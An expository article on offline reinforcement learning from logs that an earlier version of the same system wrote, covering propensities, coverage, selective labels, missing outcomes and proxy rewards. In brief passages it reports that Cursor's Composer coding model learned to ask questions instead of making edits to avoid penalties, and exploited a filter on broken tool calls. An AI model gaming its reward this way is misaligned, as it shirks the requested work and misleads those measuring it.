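# Offline reinforcement learning when the agent's own actions shape its data

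## Learning from a log that the agent itself helped to write

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. Usually the system acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, and takes no new actions during training. Sometimes people produced that record, as with patients' treatment histories. In many commercial products, though, an earlier version of the same system produced it. That version's choices determined which outcomes were observed, which situations came up and sometimes how users behaved.

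People use offline learning mostly because trial and error is expensive or dangerous where they want to apply it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as settings where collecting live data is expensive, high-stakes or too slow. Simulators help in games and robotics, but much less when patients, students or customers are part of the system, because human psychology and biology are hard to simulate accurately (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). A learner that experiments must then do so on real people, and its early decisions are the most likely to do harm because they rest on almost no data. Logs carry no such extra risk, since normal operation produces them anyway. They also accumulate unused. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and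 colleagues begin by asking how to get a training signal from the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that pass through Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft customer support chatbot in which one component decides what to do after a search has found a few candidate solutions to a user's query. The component can launch a solution, ask a yes/no question, offer a short list of options, or ask the user to rephrase. In reinforcement learning terms, this component is the *agent*, and everything outside it, including the users and the rest of the chatbot, is the *environment*. The *state* is the information the agent uses to decide, which here consists of the query, facts such as the user's operating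 system, and the list of candidates. The *action* is the option the agent picks, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. Microsoft's team took the reward mainly from the user's reply when the bot asked whether its solution had helped.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The rule is often random, and π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π chooses action a in state s. When the agent makes several decisions in a row, what counts is the *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards weighted down. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected return,

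J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

Here J(π) is the policy's *value*, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The average is over all sequences of states and actions that π might produce. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain γ as the chance that the process continues for another step, so that γ = 0.9 means a horizon of about ten decisions.

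The standard mathematical model behind these terms is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, the discount factor, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward, without the earlier history. Gazi and colleagues note that one can always satisfy this condition by defining the state as the entire history so far, although a state that large may be unworkable in practice.

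With a single decision and no next state, the model reduces to a *contextual bandit*, in which the state is usually called the *context*. Microsoft's team settled for this simpler version. They credited the user's final report of whether the problem was solved to a single clarifying question, even though a long conversation may come between the two. They eventually wanted a single agent to run whole conversations, but judged that this would take far more data and engineering than they could spare.

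### What one record holds

A log for offline learning is essentially a table with one row per decision. Each row needs the situation, the action, the reward, and the *propensity*, which is the probability with which the *logging policy* chose that action. The logging policy is the policy that was running at the time, and many papers call it the behaviour policy. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, lists exactly these four entries, and Microsoft's team recorded them. When decisions are made in sequence, each row also includes the next state.

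A self-written log differs from most other records of decisions because it includes the propensity. A hospital's files don't record how likely the doctor was to prescribe something else, and the doctor may have acted on a symptom that nobody wrote down. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates the danger of such an omission with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner whose data omit the season may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. The season is a *hidden confounder*, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome but is absent from the log.

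An agent avoids this problem if it picks its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it also records. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) states the condition as *unconfoundedness*: given the context, the action is independent of how well each option would have worked. The condition holds by construction when the system's designers wrote the randomizing policy themselves. This is an advantage over records of human decisions, but only as long as each row of the log describes what the system actually did. If other software later overrides the agent's choice, the recorded propensity may belong to an action that no user saw.

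### Who collects the data, and when

In *online* reinforcement learning, the policy being trained collects its own data, and after each update the new version acts next. Data from the policy being trained are *on-policy*. *Off-policy* learning can also use data from other policies, typically a store of everything that earlier versions of the agent did, but the agent often keeps adding to this store as it learns. In *offline* learning, a logging policy has already collected all the data, and the new policy acts in the environment only after training ends.

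Levine and colleagues make these distinctions, and they avoid the older name for offline learning, *batch reinforcement learning*, because it also refers to a procedure that collects a batch of data, updates the policy and then collects another batch. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe that procedure as a series of rounds, in each of which a fixed policy collects a batch before the policy may change for the next round. In this *repeated-batch* learning, the agent produces its own training data. The problem is offline within a round but not across rounds, because the policy that comes out of one round collects the log for the next, and any action that policy never tries will be missing from that log.

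Rounds can be almost any length. Microsoft's team updated the logging policy on a regular schedule, such as once a day, and trained each new version on data from the current and past versions. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that such a short cycle keeps the data on-policy or very nearly so. They expect staler data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. At the slow end, researchers have deployed HeartSteps, a programme that encourages physical activity through people's phones, four times. Gazi and colleagues report that the first deployment served sedentary adults in the American Midwest, the next two served people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth served adults with obesity in the Southwest. The log from one deployment can therefore describe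 people rather different from those the next one serves.

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) measures the number of rounds by counting how many times the data-collecting policy changes before the agent has learned its task. Online algorithms on standard benchmarks change it hundreds to millions of times, while repeated-batch learning is meant to need only a handful of changes.

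The problems of a self-written log also arise without a reinforcement learning algorithm. A company that trains an ordinary prediction model, acts on its predictions, and retrains it on the results goes through the same cycle, with engineers in place of the algorithm. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean et al., 2022) calls this "human-driven RL". Often, nobody has thought of the product as an agent.

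### Three ways in which actions shape the data

When the agent acts, the log records the result of that action and nothing about the alternatives. *Double Clipping* (2023), a paper on estimating a policy's value from a log, identifies this as the central difficulty, because the logged rewards come from the logging policy's choices and a new policy may choose differently. If a user got a direct answer and left unhappy, the log can't show whether asking a question first would have worked better. An agent can also learn to act in ways that keep likely failures out of the data. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code edits it made, and at one point the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues found that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened,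 so they changed the reward.

The agent's actions also determine which situations appear in the log. An assistant that never asks clarifying questions will have no examples of how to handle users' replies to them. Small differences between policies also add up over a long sequence, since each unusual action may lead to an unusual state, where the training data offer less guidance. Levine and colleagues show how much these errors can accumulate even under generous conditions. Suppose someone labels every state in the log with the correct action, and a learner trained on these labels errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead follow its own policy and get correct labels for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For a ten-step conversation and a 1% error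 rate, the bounds are 1 and 0.1 expected mistakes, leaving aside a constant in both.

**The agent's actions change the people or the environment.** A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, uses this example and distinguishes it from changes that happen whatever the agent does, such as seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations. Similarly, a routing policy that many drivers follow moves the congestion. A change that results from deploying the policy is called a *performative effect*.

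Standard offline theory allows for missing outcomes and shifting situations. Its transition function depends on the action, so it can already describe a new policy that leads to different states. But the theory requires *coverage*, which means that the log must contain the situations and actions that the new policy, or *target policy*, would produce. Jiang and Xie give the minimal condition for one common method of estimation, which is that in each situation the logging policy must have given positive probability to every action the target policy might take. One can then reweight the logged returns so that, on average, they equal the target policy's value. The condition is weak, since an action that the logging policy takes with a probability of one in a million satisfies it but will hardly ever appear in the data.

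Standard theory assumes away performative effects. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classic framework as one with a static environment, where rewards and transition probabilities stay the same while the policy changes. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most work in the field ignores the deployed policy's effect on both. Models that include this effect replace the single decision process M with a family M(π), one for each policy that might be deployed. A log written under policy π₀ is then evidence about M(π₀), but the target policy π will earn its rewards in M(π). More data from π₀ improve the estimate of M(π₀) but provide no information about M(π) without an assumption about how the two environments are related.

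The assumption that fails here is *consistency*, which *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* defines as the requirement that the reward in a given context depends only on the action taken in that context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists consistency among the conditions required to work out a policy's value from a log, along with coverage (which it calls positivity) and a version of unconfoundedness for sequences of decisions. Consistency fails if users respond to what the assistant usually does, and not only to what it does this time.

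Whether a change in users violates the ordinary model's assumptions depends on what the state includes. If the state contains the conversation so far, the model can represent a user's annoyance at a question halfway through as another transition. A user base that has learned over several months to expect a question every time is harder to model. In principle the state could include that experience too, but a log from an assistant that seldom asks questions contains no such state, so the problem becomes a complete lack of coverage.

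### What would "always ask" achieve?

A simplified example with invented figures shows how these conditions work together. A support assistant receives 1,000 ambiguous requests. It answers each one directly with probability 0.9 and asks a clarifying question with probability 0.1, whatever the request says. The reward is 1 if the request is eventually resolved and 0 if not.

| Action | Propensity | Requests | Resolved | Rate |
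|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.9 | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Ask a question | 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Both | | 1,000 | 530 | 53% |

The team that runs the assistant wonders what would happen if it always asked. The overall success rate of 53% is the value of the logging policy, not of always asking. It averages the 50% rate for direct answers and the 80% rate for questions, weighted by how often the assistant took each action in the log, which was nine direct answers for every question. If the assistant had asked half the time, with the same success rate for each action, the overall rate would have been 65%, even though the users and the quality of the questions would have been the same.

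The natural estimate for "always ask" is 80%. This estimate is fair because the assistant chose at random with the same propensity for every request, so the 100 requests that got a question are a random sample of the 1,000. If it had asked mainly when a request looked easy to clear up, the 80% would describe the easy requests, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the rest. Even with random choice, most of the answer is extrapolated from a small group. At 80%, the assistant would have resolved 800 requests instead of 530, and all 270 extra successes would come from people who actually got a direct answer. The data contain no information about a further option, such as passing the user to a human at once, because its propensity was zero.

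The 80% also comes from users who got a question about one time in ten. If the assistant always asked, some might tire of the questions and leave without replying. If each user who leaves counts as unresolved, and questions work as well as before for those who stay, "always ask" falls below the old policy's 53% once about 34% of users leave. The log contains no data for estimating that share, because none of its users had dealt with an assistant that always asks.

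## Checking what the log can and cannot answer

The log in the "always ask" example was unusually clean. The assistant recorded the probability of every action, every request had an outcome, and nobody had deleted any rows. Real logs often lack one of these properties, and collecting more data in the same way usually does not reduce the resulting bias. The checks below therefore come before any training or estimation.

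### Is the recorded probability correct?

Methods that reweight a log divide by the propensity, so a small error in a small propensity causes a large error in the weight. If an assistant took an action with probability 0.02 but recorded 0.01, every such row gets twice the weight it should. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, tested offline estimates on a commercial search engine and found that verifying the propensities was one of the most critical steps. Their most thorough check is to save the random seed behind each choice, so engineers can rerun the choice and compare the result with the log. A simpler check compares how often an action appears with how often it should. If the assistant recorded a 0.1 probability of asking a question on each of 1,000 requests, about 100 rows should contain a question, and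 150 would be a clear sign of error.

Another check uses the *importance weight*, which is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity. With correct propensities and full coverage, the weights average about 1 for any target policy. Suppose the logging policy chooses an action with probability 0.1 and the target policy chooses it with probability 0.5. The action appears in about a tenth of the rows with a weight of 5, so it adds about 0.5 to the average. Each action similarly adds about its probability under the target policy, and those probabilities sum to 1.

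Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, ran this check on a log of more than 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo. For a target policy that picks products at random, the average weight was 0.98 on banners with one product and 0.93 on banners with two. Results for longer banners were so unreliable that the team used only single-product banners in its benchmark. The average can fall below 1 even when the propensities are correct, because longer banners allow far more combinations of products, and a sample will usually miss the rarest ones, which have enormous weights.

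A log can also pair a correct propensity with the wrong action. Editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock a story in place, and *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports that typical systems then record only the editors' choice. The paper's own system logs the agent's choice at the moment of decision and adds the reward later. This may not be enough in large advertising systems. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes how a ranking model's output passes through auctions, audience targeting and business rules before anyone sees an ad, and concludes that propensities in such systems are typically neither logged nor well defined.

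### Does every action have some chance in every kind of situation?

One checks coverage by running the target policy on the logged situations and finding how likely the logging policy was to choose the same actions. Overall counts can hide gaps. For example, an assistant may ask questions in 10% of all conversations but never in those about billing.

The extreme case is deterministic logging, in which the system always takes the same action in the same situation. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that in ad auctions the highest bidder wins with probability one, so every losing ad has a propensity of zero. Any product that always picks the option with the best predicted result produces the same kind of log, even if the log contains many different actions. Some estimators get around this by using another source of randomness, such as users' clicking behaviour in *Off-Policy Evaluation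 for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026).

Reweighting cannot correct for actions missing from the log, because it only changes the weight of existing rows. Suppose a new policy would pass 20% of requests to a human, which the old assistant never did, and would resolve 60% of the rest. The reweighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If humans resolve 90% of the requests they receive, the true value is 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, but the estimate will stay near 0.48 however large the log gets. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate always leaves out exactly the reward that the target policy would earn from untried actions.

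The method in effect gives untried actions a reward of zero, so the direction of the error depends on the reward scale. Untried actions look like failures if a success counts 1 and a failure 0, but they look perfect if a success counts 0 and a failure −1, and a learner will then favour them. In an example on the second scale, Sachdeva and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, a learner may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if the worse policy takes untried actions at least 60% of the time.

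Without further assumptions, the new policy's value could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68, because humans could resolve between 0% and 100% of the requests they receive. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that expected rewards change smoothly, so that nearby cases constrain the missing ones. The average weight also reveals the gap in the data. Here it would be 0.8, and the shortfall of 0.2 from 1 is the share of the new policy's choices that the old one could never have made.

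Coverage can also be thin without being zero. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted log:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For "always ask", the 100 rows with a question each had a weight of 10 and the other 900 had a weight of 0, so the effective sample size was 1,000² / 10,000 = 100. Malmir and colleagues compute a similar figure without propensities. They train a classifier to distinguish logged ads from those the candidate policies would have shown, and derive the weights from its predictions. Since only logged rows have weights, they also estimate what share of each candidate's ads would hardly ever appear in the log. If the share is too large, they send the candidate to an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users to versions at random.

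When decisions come in sequences, a log can cover every action at every step and still have too little data to evaluate a policy. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves this with an agent in one of two identical-looking corridors, which offer different chances of a reward at the end. At each step the agent can continue or go through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. The target policy always continues, but the evaluator doesn't know where "continue" leads on the first step. The logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 and visits both corridors often. However, once the agent goes through a gate, the reward no longer depends on where the first step led, so only episodes without any gate are informative. These make up about 15% of episodes with 4 steps and about one in 22,000 with 24 steps. To be right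 90% of the time, even the best possible estimator needs 43 logged episodes in the first case and 143,982 in the second, while seven episodes from the target policy itself would be enough in either. Jajoo built this case to be hard, and most logs will lose less information, but it is still worth counting how many logged episodes follow the target policy from start to finish.

### Outcomes that exist only for accepted cases

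A court finds out whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases that person. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Outcomes like these, which exist only after a certain decision, are called *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that past bail decisions hide the outcomes that courts want risk tools to predict. In a self-written log, an earlier version of the agent made the decisions that determined which outcomes were recorded.

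A model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of outcome Y for a person with features X given that someone decided to accept them (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). Its users want P(Y | X), the probability for anyone with those features, accepted or not.

The two can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical lender's officers might approve low-income applicants only on strong evidence, such as a signed job offer, that the database does not store.

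| Recorded income | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved | Default rate of the rejected, had they got loans | True rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40% | 34% |
| High | 1,000 | 900 | 108 (12%) | 30% | 13.8% |

A model fitted to the approved loans rates people with low incomes as the safer group. Testing it on held-out approved loans would support this mistaken rating, since the same officers selected those loans too. If the lender then approves all 1,000 low-income applicants, it will expect 100 defaults and get 340. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining on the newly accepted cases does not always correct such errors.

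In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) found a similar reversal in data from the lending company LendingClub. Of 390,644 applications from 2012, 180,903 had credit scores below the company's minimum, and none of those led to a loan. Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the worst 5% of cases. One, which gave extra weight to defaults, did best on the issued loans but worst on the estimated results for all applicants. Those estimates extrapolate to people who never got loans, so the reversal is uncertain. Lenders have long tried to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid, but *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik which found that the necessary assumption holds only under narrow conditions.

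Mansouri's own method sets a limit on how much accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features could differ, then reports every result that fits. The limit, Γ, applies to the ratio between the two groups' odds of default. If half of the accepted applicants default and Γ is 2, the rate among the rejected could be from a third to two thirds. Γ has to come from outside knowledge. In the invented example, the odds of default are 1 to 9 for approved low-income applicants and 2 to 3 for rejected ones. The ratio is 6, so a range based on Γ = 3 would exclude the true default rate among the rejected.

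Mansouri also deliberately hid some known repayment outcomes, with a true Γ of 3. On the worst 5% of cases, ranges with the correct Γ ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models correctly and left 23 undecided. Assuming that hidden and visible cases did not differ produced a ranking for every pair, but 16 of 120 rankings, across two definitions of the worst cases, were wrong.

### When can accepted cases stand in for rejected ones?

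One can weight each accepted case by one divided by its probability of acceptance, so that people who were unlikely to be accepted count for more. This gives a single correct value if the log contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every case had some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on similar conditions for its single values, and derives ranges for settings in which a judge sees information missing from the database.

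De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the second condition rarely holds. In New Hampshire, for example, courts may be unable to release a defendant arrested for murder, so there may be no such cases to reweight. They suggest accepting the experts' prediction wherever experts consistently reject. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot establish whether consistent experts are right or share a bias. The idea is even weaker for a log the agent wrote itself, where consistent rejections may come from a single program repeating the same mistake.

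Disagreement between decision-makers is more useful. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to a strict judge, who releases half of all defendants, and a lenient one, who releases 90%. Of everyone who faces the strict judge, 10% go free and reoffend. Anywhere from none to all of the detained half would have reoffended if released, so the reoffending rate if everyone were released lies between 10% and 60%. Of everyone who faces the lenient judge, 25% go free and reoffend and 10% are detained, so the range is 25% to 35%. Because cases are assigned at random, both ranges apply to the same population, and the narrower one holds for all defendants.

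*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) generalizes this reasoning by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit over all decision-makers. A single value requires a further assumption, for instance that unrecorded facts shift every judge's probability of release by the same amount. Chen, Li and Mao consider such assumptions often implausible. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes and ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained on the ranges did better, even in simulations where the further assumption was true, perhaps because the single-value method depends on a ratio that is hard to estimate.

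Versions of an agent can serve as the judges if the company assigned users to them at random. Versions that ran in different months may have served different users, so comparing them requires more assumptions.

### Outcomes that are missing for other reasons

Some outcomes are missing from the log because users close the window, patients leave hospital, or people don't answer surveys. The effect on an estimate depends on whether the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing. If people on phones skip a survey more often than people on computers, and nothing else affects who replies, the replies within each group still represent the whole group. Such outcomes are *missing at random*. If people skip the survey because they are unhappy, the outcomes are *missing not at random*, since the outcome itself affects whether it is recorded.

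Suppose users of the support assistant report 80% of successes and only 20% of failures. The 50% success rate of direct answers would then look like 80%, and the 80% success rate of clarifying questions would look like 94%. The difference between the two actions would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 14.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse how value estimates are affected when people permanently drop out of a sequence of decisions. They prove that an estimator that uses only the observed steps converges to the right value if outcomes are missing at random. If dropping out depends on the missing reward or next state, the estimator can remain biased however large the log is. Their correction weights each observed step by the inverse of the probability of observing it. In the survey example, each reported failure would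 get a weight of 5 and each reported success 1.25, which restores the true rates.

Those probabilities are hard to estimate because they depend on outcomes that nobody saw. Wang and colleagues use a *shadow variable*, which helps predict the outcome but has no further influence on whether the outcome is missing, given the outcome, the state and the action. For hospital patients, they chose the previous score on a consciousness scale.

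In simulations with 1,000 people, estimates from only the observed steps were 0.61 too low on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 82% of the time. With 500 people the figure was 90%, so more data increased confidence in a wrong answer. The correction reduced the average error to 0.02 and raised the figure to 94%. On real records of sepsis patients, it changed the estimates by at most 0.11, well within their margin of error. Wang and colleagues also deleted steps from 4,490 complete patient histories under a rule of their own. The estimated value of the doctors' policy fell from 1.08 to 0.50, and the correction brought it back to 0.99, though with a wide interval. The simulations and the deletion test, where the right answer was known, both used dropout rules that suited the method. In practice, nobody can tell from the observed data which kind of missingness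 is present, so someone has to judge from knowledge of why people leave.

A log can hide missing data by recording it as an ordinary value. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical datasets that count untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend even fewer tests for them. Similarly, a reward of zero in an agent's log may mean that the action failed, that nobody measured the result, or that the result has not arrived yet, and one should find out which. Clicks on sensational headlines, for example, come quickly and can temporarily make those articles look better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues therefore wait the same length of time for every record before training on it.

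### Records that someone removed

The Criteo log contains every banner that got a click but only a random 10% of the rest, because Lefortier and colleagues filtered it to save space. Counting rows in the single-product part of the file gives a click rate of about 5%, while the true rate was about 0.54%. They published the filtering rule, so anyone can correct for it by counting each unclicked row ten times.

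If a team drops all conversations with only one user message, it deletes every conversation in which the user left after a clarifying question, and no weighting can recover those conversations. An agent may also learn to exploit a filter, as Composer did when Cursor discarded its broken tool calls. The best check is to compare each action's row count and success rate in the filtered data with the live system's counts from before any cleaning.

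### Information that the log lacks

An agent uses live data to make decisions, but the log may keep only some of that data, or a later version of it. At MSN, for example, separate processes could update users' browsing histories and click statistics. The missing information can be a hidden confounder, like the holiday season in the airline ticket example. A user's level of experience could be one too, if the support assistant could see it and preferred to question experienced users, but the log did not include it.

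| User | Asked a question | Resolved | Answered directly | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| New | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All, as in the log | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 280 (56%) |

Each action would resolve 65% of requests if the assistant used it for everyone. Asking seems far better than answering in the last row only because experienced users got most of the questions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between seeing and doing, since the outcomes that accompany an action in passive data may differ from those that would follow if one imposed it.

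Recording the propensities solves this problem even though the user's experience is still missing from the log. The assistant asked experienced users with probability 0.8 and new ones with probability 0.2. Dividing by these probabilities gives the correct estimate, 360/0.8 + 40/0.2 = 650 resolved requests out of 1,000. A team without recorded propensities might estimate them from the log, where half of all requests led to a question. It would then get 400/0.5 = 800 and could not detect the mistake from the log.

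### What each defect leaves

| Defect | Symptom in the data | What one can still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing propensities | Actions appear too often or too rarely; average weight far from 1 | A point value if engineers can recompute the propensities or the log holds everything the policy used; otherwise a range |
| Overrides logged as the agent's choices | Actions that the agent could not have chosen | A point value for periods without overrides; nothing about choices that users never saw |
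| Deterministic logging, or zero propensity for some actions | Same action every time in the same situation; average weight below 1 | Nothing about the untried actions; a range for a policy that sometimes takes them |
| Thin coverage | Small effective sample size; few episodes that follow the target policy throughout | A point value with a wide margin of error |
| Selective labels | No outcomes after rejections | A point value if the log explains the decisions and every case had some chance of acceptance; otherwise a range |
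| Outcomes missing at random | More gaps in some recorded groups than in others | A point value |
| Outcomes missing not at random | No sure sign; results may look better or worse than in an independent sample | A point value with a valid shadow variable; otherwise a range |
| Filtered records | Row counts or success rates differ from those of the live system | A point value if the filter's rule is known and kept some records of every kind; nothing about kinds that it removed entirely |
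| Hidden confounding | None in the log itself | A point value if the log holds the true propensities; otherwise a range |

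## Scoring logged actions by what happened later

A log can pass every check described so far and still lack a reward to train on. Its outcomes may arrive too late, a single result may cover a long series of actions, or nobody may have scored the actions. An online shop, for example, may wait weeks to learn whether a recommendation led to a purchase. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, point out that most of these purchases are still unknown when training starts. Robotics, driving and healthcare produce large logs without rewards because scoring them is expensive, according to *RENEW* (2026).

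In all these cases the team needs a *retrospective reward*, a score it gives to a logged action after the fact. The score can come from the eventual outcome, an earlier sign of it, human judges, or the way users react.

### Wait for the outcome, or use an early sign?

Waiting for the outcome gives the right reward but slows learning. Spotify, for example, wants to recommend podcasts that people keep returning to over 60 days, but a new podcast has no 60-day results until two months after release. The usual alternative is a *proxy*, an early measurement used in place of the outcome, such as whether a listener comes back the next day.

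*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) compared both options with a third, a model that predicts a podcast's 60-day result from the days observed so far and updates the prediction as more days come in. The model learns how early listening relates to later listening from the complete histories of older podcasts. It also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, so the recommender doesn't stop suggesting a podcast too early when it may still turn out well.

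The comparison used simulations based on real listening histories for 200 podcasts. For the first 60 days, waiting for full results did about as badly as using the next-day proxy. Waiting improved once the first full results arrived, while the proxy kept losing reward throughout. The updating model did only slightly worse than a hypothetical recommender that saw every outcome immediately. In another simulation, a new podcast replaced the oldest one every day, so waiting never caught up, and the updating model lost less than half as much reward as either alternative. Its advantage came from the older histories, without which it did about as well as waiting.

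Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of users, comparing the updating model with a ranking system that waited for 60-day results. It adopted the updating model afterwards. The tested version did no deliberate exploration, so the result supports the prediction method more than the full algorithm.

A proxy can also rank actions backwards. Suppose a marketplace sends each of two messages to 1,000 people. The first message gets 300 clicks and leads to 30 hires, all by people who clicked. The second gets 100 clicks and leads to 50 hires, 40 of them by people who clicked. With either message, people who click are far more likely to hire someone. Yet a policy that maximizes clicks will choose the first message, which leads to fewer hires.

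In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) found signs of this at the online marketplace Thumbtack, which was training a system to choose among five push notifications. The reward was a same-day signal that correlated with later conversions across individual users. Across the five messages, however, the rank correlation between the average signal and the conversion rate was about −0.8, so the system was learning to prefer the messages that converted worst. The correlation became positive when the signal was measured over a longer window. Five messages are too few to establish such a correlation, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a warning rather than a finding.

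They reproduced the effect on public data where the right answers were known. The task was to classify forest types, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence. As they gave rare types increasing weight in training, the policy that followed the proxy went from 50% better than always choosing the best single type to 83% worse. At one intermediate setting it was already 27% worse, even though the proxy still correlated with the truth at +0.32 across cases. The useful check is therefore to compare each action's average proxy with its average outcome, using older records that have both.

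A long-delayed outcome also limits how soon anyone can judge a new policy. Lee and colleagues calculate this wait by adding the time before the first rewards arrive, the time to collect enough cases and the time for the final outcomes to mature. More traffic shortens only the time to collect cases.

### Combining a few outcomes with many early signs

The team doesn't have to choose between scarce outcomes and plentiful proxies. Takehi and colleagues train a model to predict the final reward from the situation, the action and the early signs. They use the prediction for every record and correct it wherever the true outcome is known. Leaving aside the weights that adjust for the choice of action, each record's score is

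score = q̂ + (o / p) · (r − q̂).

Here q̂ is the predicted reward, r is the true reward, o is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if not, and p is the probability that it is known. Suppose the model predicts an average success rate of 60% for 1,000 conversations, and the team knows the outcomes of 200 chosen at random. If the model also predicted 60% for those 200 but only 50% succeeded, the correction lowers the overall estimate to 50%. Using the early signs makes the estimate less noisy, and the known outcomes correct for bias in the predictions.

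This correction works if the chance of knowing an outcome depends only on the recorded situation. If successes get reported sooner than failures, the correction is biased, as with the missing survey replies in the previous section.

Takehi and colleagues tested the method on records from a video platform where 1,411 users had watched all 3,317 videos. They hid 80% of the target rewards, which measured how much of each video a user watched. The combined method beat learning from the known rewards alone and learning from proxies alone. However, two of the four proxies were calculated from the same viewing figures that were supposed to be hidden, so the result may overstate how well the method works.

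### Relabelling a log with a reward model

If nobody scored the log, a team can have people score a sample, fit a *reward model* that predicts their scores, use it to score every record, and then train a policy on the scored log. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes an early large example, a robotics system whose log held more than 400 hours of robot experience. Some of that experience came from human operators, and the rest came from random movements and earlier versions of the trained agents.

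People defined a new task, such as stacking a green block on a red one, by watching recorded attempts and drawing a curve under each video to show how close the robot was to success. This method, called *reward sketching*, lets one person score hundreds of frames a minute. For a lifting task, they sketched 894 of about 37,900 episodes, roughly 2.4%.

Annotators agreed well on which moments in an episode were better but used the scale differently. One might draw a curve from 0.2 to 0.6 where another drew one from 0.4 to 0.9. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the model mainly on the order of frames within the same episode. Whenever the sketch put frame q more than 0.2 above frame t, the loss was

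max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1),

where r is the model's predicted reward. The loss is zero only if the model puts q at least 0.1 above t. If it predicts 0.50 for t and 0.55 for q, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.05. A second loss anchored the scale. It pushed frames that the annotator marked as successful to at least 0.9 and all others to 0.7 or below.
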